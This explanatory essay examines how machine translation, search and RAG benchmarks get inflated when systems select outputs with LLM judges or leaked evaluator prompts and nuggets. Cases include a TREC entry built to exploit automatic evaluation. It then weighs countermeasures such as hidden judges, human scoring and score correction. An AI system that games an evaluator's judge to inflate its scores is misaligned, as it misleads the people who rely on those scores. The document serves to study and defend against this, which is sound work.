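In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used human raters to test whether higher metric scores reflected better translations. They generated 128 translations of each text with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. Human raters then marked the errors in the chosen translations and in translations from greedy decoding. The raters covered 400 text segments in each of six language pairs, and the same rater scored all the translations of a segment.

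Choosing translations by a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, even though other neural metrics scored them significantly better.

In one Chinese sentence, a seller tells a customer who asked about an order that it hasn't shipped yet but could go out in the afternoon. Selecting with two metrics, MetricX and xCOMET-XXL, produced a fluent translation in which the seller didn't have the item in stock. The rater marked this as a serious accuracy error. Both metrics scored this translation higher than the greedy one, which had no such error, so using one metric to check the other wouldn't have caught the mistake.

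However, selection did work when it combined several metrics. One version ranked all 128 candidates on each metric and took the candidate with the best average rank. Raters found the selected translations significantly better than greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that different metrics have different biases, which partly cancel out in the average. This explanation is consistent with the formula, because averaging away unrelated errors raises the correlation between J and true quality.

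Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think selection used to help by making translations more fluent, but newer models are already fluent, so selection has less to improve and the metrics' biases matter more. If they are right, a selection method that helped one generation of models may not help the next. However, each translation had only one rater, and the comparison was again with greedy decoding instead of a random candidate.

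Automatic metrics and human evaluators also disagreed in WMT's 2025 contest, where Kocmi and colleagues had warned that reranking might bias the automatic scores. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but did considerably worse than the top systems in human evaluation. The organisers call the automatic scores biased, though the result alone doesn't establish that selection caused the gap. Even if its automatic scores were inflated, the system was still the best of those restricted to smaller models and approved data.

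### A relevance judge that also ranks

The clearest case of real improvement and inflation together comes from search. In 2024, 75 systems found passages for the same queries in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. An automatic tool, described in *UMBRELA* (2024), gave an LLM each query and passage and had it grade the passage's relevance. Human assessors independently graded the passages for 27 queries. The tool needs no human-written answer, so participants can run it themselves, as they can with RL_F.

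In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), Upadhyay and colleagues found that UMBRELA and the human assessors ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. They concluded that the automatic grades could replace fully manual ones for comparing systems.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. To simulate every participant using UMBRELA as a last step, they reordered each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new rankings with both UMBRELA's grades and the human grades.

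Reordering consistently improved the systems according to the human grades. This is strong support for the view that selection helps users, because the human assessors had no part in choosing the order. But UMBRELA also became worse at telling which system was better:

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau before reordering | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
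| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The 0.63 should be compared with 0.84 rather than 0.89, because the 0.89 includes 15 weak systems that are easy to tell apart from the rest. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that UMBRELA and the human assessors ordered differently rose from 8% to 18%.

Agreement on the leading systems was already weak before reordering, and it fell by only 0.07 among the top 20. The top ten and top five have no earlier figures for comparison. The −0.40 for the top five means that UMBRELA ordered three of the ten pairs as people did and seven in reverse, which could easily be chance.

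Part of the fall may also be range restriction, since reordering by the same grades probably made the systems more alike.

The scores were also too high. Clarke and Dietz used NDCG, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top and reaches 1 for a perfect order. After reordering, 12 systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. Some of this gap may come from UMBRELA's leniency, since Upadhyay and colleagues found that human assessors graded many passages lower than UMBRELA did.

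Clarke's team submitted two contest entries that relied on LLM judgements. For one, the team used an LLM judge to reorder the organisers' baseline ranking, which raised it from ninth to fourth place with human assessors and from seventh to third with UMBRELA. The team designed the other to exploit the automatic evaluation, and it placed fifth with UMBRELA but 28th with the human assessors. Using LLM judgements therefore doesn't by itself determine how much of a gain is real.

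### What leaked prompts and nuggets can do

In the TREC simulation, systems had the evaluator's verdicts on their own passages. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system knows other parts of the evaluation. It used 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC task. For each request, human assessors had written, without help from an LLM, 10 to 20 nuggets, which are key facts written as questions with their answers.

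An LLM judge called Auto-ARGUE checked each sentence of a report. It looked for the nuggets that the sentence covered, and for support from the sources that the sentence cited. Dietz and colleagues gave their own report-writing system, Crucible, either the judge's prompts, the human-written nuggets or both. The percentages are relative increases over the same system without this information:

| What the system knew | Effect on the automatic scores |
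|---|---|
| The judge's prompts | Citation support rose by 18–20%, and nuggets per sentence by 11–140% |
| The nuggets | The share of nuggets covered rose by 44–59% |
| Both | All four measures reached 0.97–0.99 |

With access to the prompts, Crucible usually covered fewer nuggets than before, because it left out sentences that the judge would have rejected. This resembles selection for faithfulness, which can raise precision but lower coverage.

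The near-perfect scores don't show what a team could achieve in MTRAGEval, because the nuggets correspond roughly to reference answers, which the organisers kept secret. The public scoring scripts correspond to the judge's prompts, so the comparable result is the 18–20% rise in citation support. Like RL_F, citation support measures whether sources support claims.

Systems may still be able to guess secret references. Crucible produced some nuggets that closely matched the human-written ones without having access to them. Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when an LLM drafts the nuggets and people only filter them. MTRAG's reference answers may carry a similar risk, since annotators made most of them by correcting a model's replies.

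#### Whether the reports were better

Dietz and colleagues don't consider the near-perfect scores a real achievement. They compared two reports on one topic, the first from the ordinary system and the second from the system with both the prompts and the nuggets. The team disagreed on which contained more relevant facts. One member found the second report's citations more faithful, and they recommend that future systems adopt the citation check. The comparison is inconclusive because it covered only two reports and the researchers judged them themselves, but it suggests that the gain in automatic scores was partly real.

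They later entered versions of the system in TREC's 2025 tasks. In a task that used Auto-ARGUE, checking citations with the judge's prompts raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. Different approaches all scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so the measure could no longer distinguish them. In another task, human assessors checked the citations and still found clear differences between approaches, with scores from 0.59 to 0.80. Because the tasks differ, the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't measure how much the Auto-ARGUE scores were inflated.

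### A test that would separate the two positions

The missing evidence for RaguTeam's system is a human comparison of selected and randomly chosen answers from the same pool. It would work like this:

1. For each question, keep all seven candidates. Take the one that the judge selected, and draw one of the other six at random.
2. Give both answers to human raters in random order, together with the passages and without saying which is which. The raters mark each claim as supported or unsupported, so that their scores are on the same scale as RL_F.
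3. Score the same two answers with the team's judge and with the official metric.
4. Compare the average difference between the two answers on all three scores. Multiplying each difference by 6/7 gives the gain over a random choice among all seven.

Drawing both answers from the same pool isolates the effect of selection. A comparison with greedy decoding also includes the effect of sampling, and a comparison with the organisers' baseline also includes the effect of better models and instructions.

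Suppose the official metric shows a gain of 0.08. If the human raters also find a gain of 0.08, the improvement is real. If they find 0.03, a little over a third of it is real, and if they find no difference, the whole gain is inflation. The raters should also record coverage, since a selected answer may be more faithful only because it leaves more out.

An independent automatic judge could replace the raters, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the judge that chose the answers. Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee this, and human ratings would still be needed to check it. Scoring the random choices with the organisers' judge would be cheap, but it wouldn't show how much of the rise in RL_F was real.

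The test needs a fairly large sample. Suppose the difference between the human scores of two answers to the same question has a standard deviation of 0.20 and a true mean of 0.03. Raters would have to compare the answers to about 350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that mean difference at the usual 5% significance level. Task B had only 332 suitable questions, so even a human check of all of them could miss a real improvement of this size.

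## Evaluation designs that limit the leak

Bondarenko and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks restrict reference-less metrics to the evaluation phase, so that only the organisers can run them and teams can't compute the official RL_F on their own candidates. But the rule would not have stopped RaguTeam, which selected its answers with a simple rating from GPT-4o-mini and didn't need the official script.

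### Keeping the metric secret

Withholding a scoring script is weak protection because participants can rebuild most of what it does. They know what faithfulness means, they have the passages, and they can use any capable model to check answers against them. GPT-4o-mini's scores already tracked the official ones fairly closely. The restriction is little burden to organisers, but it deprives honest teams of a tool for finding faults in their systems.

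Organisers can also hide which judge model and prompts they use. Dietz and colleagues suggest this kind of safeguard, along with varied prompts and hidden nuggets. Their system Crucible raised its citation support by 18–20% when it filtered sentences with the judge's exact prompt, so keeping the prompt secret should prevent some of that gain. A team could probably still recover part of the gain by writing its own prompt for the same purpose.

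Even knowing what an evaluation measures helps developers score higher, and organisers can hardly keep the goal of a contest secret. Dietz and colleagues compared Crucible, which they built for this evaluation, with GINGER, a similar system built for a different one. Crucible scored at least 16% higher on every measure, and up to 100% higher on some. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing the measures.

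A judge only needs to stay secret until submissions close. Organisers could publish the definition of faithfulness in advance, choose the judge model and prompt after the deadline, and then release both. However, participants could not report faults in the prompt before it affected the results.

### Keeping the questions secret

Organisers can instead hold back the test inputs and have participants submit systems. Participants then can't read the test questions, or try several systems on them and submit the best.

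Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests whether a model can answer a request using only a supplied document. Jacovi and colleagues released 860 examples and kept the other 859 private. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the contest platform Kaggle now owns the private sets of the wider FACTS suite, runs the leading models on the tests and publishes the results.

The suite's overall score averages accuracy on the public and private sets, so a developer could still raise it by tuning a model on the public examples. A large gap between the public and private scores would reveal a model tuned to particular examples. If a model had instead learned a style the judges overrate, the gap would not reveal it, because the judges would overrate that style on both sets.

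Hidden inputs also don't prevent per-instance selection. RaguTeam's system of seven models and a judge could run on hidden questions just as it ran on visible ones, because the judge is part of the system. Organisers could limit the number of model calls per question, but this limit would also rule out legitimate methods.

Having the whole system would, however, let them experiment. They could replace its judge with a random choice, score both versions, and repeat the comparison on new questions.

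The main drawback is that the organisers have to run other people's software. RaguTeam's system called commercial models from three companies, so the organisers would have to pay for those calls and let the test questions leave their computers. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms built for such blind evaluation, such as TIRA, which TREC's Auto-Judge track uses.

### Using several judges

A panel of judges makes it harder to exploit the mistakes of any one model. The first version of FACTS Grounding averaged the verdicts of three judges from different companies, because a judge might favour responses from its own model family (Google DeepMind, 2024).

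Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompt templates for each judge on about 400 responses with human labels, and kept the best one. These are the error rates with the chosen prompts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses accepted | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

The three judges accepted 45%, 56% and 32% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept the same ungrounded response only 8% of the time. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 32%. A panel is therefore more useful when its members make different mistakes, but the evidence from translation indicates that related judges make many of the same ones.

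These are 2024 models, and the second version of the benchmark uses newer judges. Elsewhere in the suite, the organisers have moved away from panels. For short factual questions, *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, because a panel that added OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 produced the same rankings. Using a single judge is reasonable when it only has to compare a short response with a known answer, but a model's preferences can affect the verdict more when it judges faithfulness.

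A panel of three similarly priced judges costs about three times as much as one judge. It also offers little protection if participants know which models are on it, since a team can use the same three models to select its answers.

### Adding scores that faithfulness can't replace

Organisers can combine a faithfulness score with a measure of coverage or a comparison against a hidden reference. Choosing answers for their faithfulness then raises the combined score less, and can lower it if those answers leave out relevant facts. MTRAGEval combined RL_F with two reference-based scores. FACTS Grounding has a weaker safeguard, an eligibility check that rejects responses that don't address the request.

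RAGTIME, a TREC track on writing reports from news articles in several languages, uses an F1 of two measures. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, define them as follows:

- **Sentence support** is the share of sentences that their citations support. If a sentence cites several documents, each one must fully support it.
- **Nugget coverage** is the share of nuggets that the report states in a supported sentence.

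A report with a sentence support of 0.50 and a nugget coverage of 0.20 has an F1 of 0.29. Raising support to 0.99 without changing coverage would bring F1 to only 0.33, so a team would do better to look for missing facts. Such low coverage is realistic, since human assessors put the highest nugget coverage of any RAGTIME system at about 0.23.

This design's weakness is that participants may guess the nuggets. Assessors wrote RAGTIME's main nuggets themselves, which took considerable work. They read documents in up to four languages and completed 34 of the 61 planned report requests. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain that the track reduced the work by having LLMs draft nuggets for assessors to edit. Participants with similar LLMs can probably guess more of the nuggets drafted this way.

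The 2026 edition of RAGTIME adds a task in which systems predict the questions a report should answer, and assessors match the predictions with the nuggets. The results should indicate how much of a hidden reference a participant can guess.

#### Distractor passages

Bondarenko and colleagues also recommend pairing unanswerable questions with irrelevant passages. This would remove the empty-passage shortcut, which probably helped RaguTeam more than selection did. It would also penalize careless selection, though it wouldn't prevent metric leakage.

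Suppose a user asks whether a library opens on Sundays, and the passages give only its Friday hours. Five of a team's seven models reply that they don't know, and two reply that the library closes at 6 p.m. on Fridays. A judge that checks only whether claims are supported may select one of the Friday answers. Under MTRAG's rule, that answer would score 0, while a refusal would have scored 1. To benefit from selection, the team would need a judge that also detects when the passages don't answer the question.

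Distractors need checking, because a passage that looks irrelevant may contain part of the answer. Organisers could take distractors from search results that annotators rejected while writing the benchmark.

### Disclosure and a random control

Organisers can require teams to describe how they chose their outputs. The WMT (2026) task on automated evaluation expects each participant to provide a one-paragraph description for the organisers' overview and a paper of four to six pages. We know about RaguTeam's selection only from a paper of this kind.

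A useful disclosure would include the judge, its prompt, the number of candidates per question, and whether the team selected answers one by one or picked one model for the whole test. Writing it would take perhaps an hour. It doesn't lower an inflated score, and organisers can't easily check it, but readers can at least see which results need caution.

Another option is a random-selection control, in which the team submits a second set of answers, drawn at random from the same candidates, and the organisers score both sets. RaguTeam ran this comparison itself, but almost certainly with the judge that had selected the answers. Official scores for both sets would show how much selection had raised the official result, but not how much of that increase was a real improvement in the answers.

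IBM scored only one run per team, so scoring a full second run may cost too much. A sample of questions would be enough to detect a large effect. If the difference in score between two answers to the same question has a standard deviation of 0.20, about 55 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the gain of 0.076 that RaguTeam measured. The organisers would have to choose the questions and make the random draw themselves, because otherwise a team could submit weak answers as its control.

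### Human scoring

Human evaluation is the best safeguard because participants can't run it themselves before submitting. It is also the most expensive, so organisers have to decide which outputs people should judge.

In WMT's 2025 contest, the organisers chose most systems for human evaluation by their automatic scores, so an inflated score could get a system selected. In the TREC 2025 RAG track, assessors instead judged the submissions that each group had given the highest priority. An inflated score therefore didn't help a run get judged, though a group could still prioritise the wrong run.

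The track's assessors judged answers to 22 of its 105 questions. They checked whether the answers contained the essential nuggets and whether the first document cited for each sentence supported it. LLMs also assessed both, and Upadhyay and colleagues found their judgements reliable for ranking whole systems but less reliable for single questions.

The LLM was more lenient about nuggets. These are the shares of essential nuggets covered by the two runs that the assessors ranked highest, using the same nuggets for both judgements:

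| Run | Assessors | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The order of the two runs depends on the judge. With only 22 questions, a difference of 0.02 could be chance in either column.

#### Crucible's human scores

RAGTIME offers a direct test of a system that had filtered its output with the evaluator's prompts. Dietz and colleagues entered several versions of Crucible, and the track scored short reports with both an automatic judge, Auto-ARGUE, and human assessors. Two of the entries seem to differ mainly in whether they used the citation filter. I infer this from their names and from the lower of their automatic scores, which matches the unfiltered score that Dietz and colleagues report.

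| Crucible run | Sentence support, Auto-ARGUE | Sentence support, assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently unfiltered | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Apparently filtered | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The filter raised the automatic score by 0.12 and the human score by 0.05, so a little under half of the gain appears to be real. The assessors gave another Crucible run the highest sentence support of any run, at 0.64. This fits the pattern in search, where using the evaluator's judge both improved results and inflated the scores.

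GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 citation judgements behind the human scores, because an error in assigning the work had left them undone. On a sample that people had judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. If all the missing judgements had been "supported", the order of the systems would have changed substantially, with a Kendall's tau of only 0.48 against the published order.

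Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The automatic scores support this conclusion much better than the human scores do, since human assessors marked about a third of even the best system's sentences as not fully supported.

#### What human scoring costs

RAGTIME's organisers lacked the resources for human scoring of the long reports (up to 10,000 characters), so only Auto-ARGUE scored those. On the short reports, its ranking of systems by F1 had a Kendall's tau of 0.62 with the human ranking. That agreement is high enough to help separate good systems from bad ones, but too low to decide between systems with similar scores.

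In WMT's 2026 evaluation task, participants submit metrics, which are scored on how well they predict human ratings of translations. Only the organisers hold those ratings, so no participant can compute its final score in advance. The organisers dropped English–Korean because they couldn't obtain human ratings for it.

The same task invites researchers, called Breakers, to write examples that they expect metrics to score wrongly. The organisers mix these examples into the test data, the metrics' developers score everything, and the Breakers then analyse the mistakes.

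A faithfulness benchmark could test its judge in this way before relying on it. Breakers might submit irrelevant sentences copied from the passages, or empty phrases such as "the document discusses". But participants could exploit a published list of the judge's weaknesses, so organisers would need to fix the judge before the contest opened.

### Correcting scores afterwards

If a metric has already influenced the outputs, organisers can try to estimate what it would have scored without that influence. Pombal and colleagues do this for translation with MintAdjust, which takes three steps:

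1. Collect translations from a system that didn't use the interfering metric, and score them with that metric and several others.
2. Train a model to predict the interfering metric's score for each translation from the other metrics' scores.
3. Replace the interfering metric's real scores with the predicted ones for every system in the contest.

Suppose COMET usually gives 87 to translations with a certain combination of scores on the other metrics, but gives 89 to one that was selected using COMET. MintAdjust replaces the 89 with 87, which removes the extra two points whether they are an error or a real improvement that only COMET could detect.

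Pombal and colleagues tested the method on WMT's 2024 data, where a Tower system had used COMET to select its translations. They predicted COMET scores from four other metrics, using translations that Tower had generated by greedy decoding. The predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

To measure success, they compared Tower with each competitor and checked whether the metric agreed with human raters. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, also considers how confident each side is. If pₕ is the p-value for one system being better according to people, and pₘ is the p-value according to the metric, the pair scores 1 − |pₕ − pₘ|. These are averages over 11 language pairs:

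| Metric | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Over all competitors, MintAdjust gained a negligible 0.0001. It agreed better with people in several language pairs but much worse for English to Ukrainian, where agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

Against the strongest competitors (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), it improved on COMET in five language pairs and matched it in the other six. About 60% of the average gain came from Japanese to Chinese, where agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.27 but remained very poor.

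Other versions did better, and the best reached 0.866 over all competitors by using only reference-based metrics and learning from all the other systems. But Pombal and colleagues found it by trying 18 combinations on the same test data, so its score is probably too high, just as an answer's score is when it is picked as the highest-scoring of several candidates.

Organisers using MintAdjust must also know which metric interfered and have outputs that it didn't influence, and they may lack either. The other metrics must be less distorted than the one they correct, which isn't guaranteed if they resemble it. The main test of MintAdjust covered only one affected system.

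An equivalent for MTRAGEval could use the organisers' baseline models to predict RL_F from the two reference-based scores. The fit would probably be looser than in translation, because those scores also reward completeness. A short, perfectly faithful answer might therefore lose some of the RL_F it deserved.

### Does secrecy do more harm than good?

Several of these safeguards depend on secrecy, and researchers have good reasons to object. Outsiders cannot reproduce a score from a secret judge or find the faults in hidden data. Bondarenko and colleagues found the empty passages and the incorrect reference answers because they could see them. If MTRAGEval had kept everything private, those flaws might have gone unnoticed for years.

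Keeping the metric secret also makes it harder for teams to check their own systems. A team needs a faithfulness metric during development to find out whether its chatbot invents things, and Deutsch and colleagues recommend using such metrics as diagnostics. A large company can build a good substitute for a hidden metric, but a small team may not be able to, so secrecy could widen the gap between them.

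Most of these objections have good answers. Organisers can publish a development set with a working metric and keep only the final test private, as FACTS Grounding does. Teams can then check their systems as often as they like, and others can reproduce their results on the public data. To keep evaluations both reusable and protected, Dietz and colleagues propose a blind platform where researchers can run new experiments on hidden data.

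Secrecy can also be temporary. MTRAGEval's organisers planned to release the full test conversations after the deadline, and they could have disclosed the choice of judge then too. Outsiders could then examine everything, although the organisers would have to write new questions for the next contest. Permanent secrecy is much harder to defend, because outsiders have to trust that the organisers have found their own mistakes.
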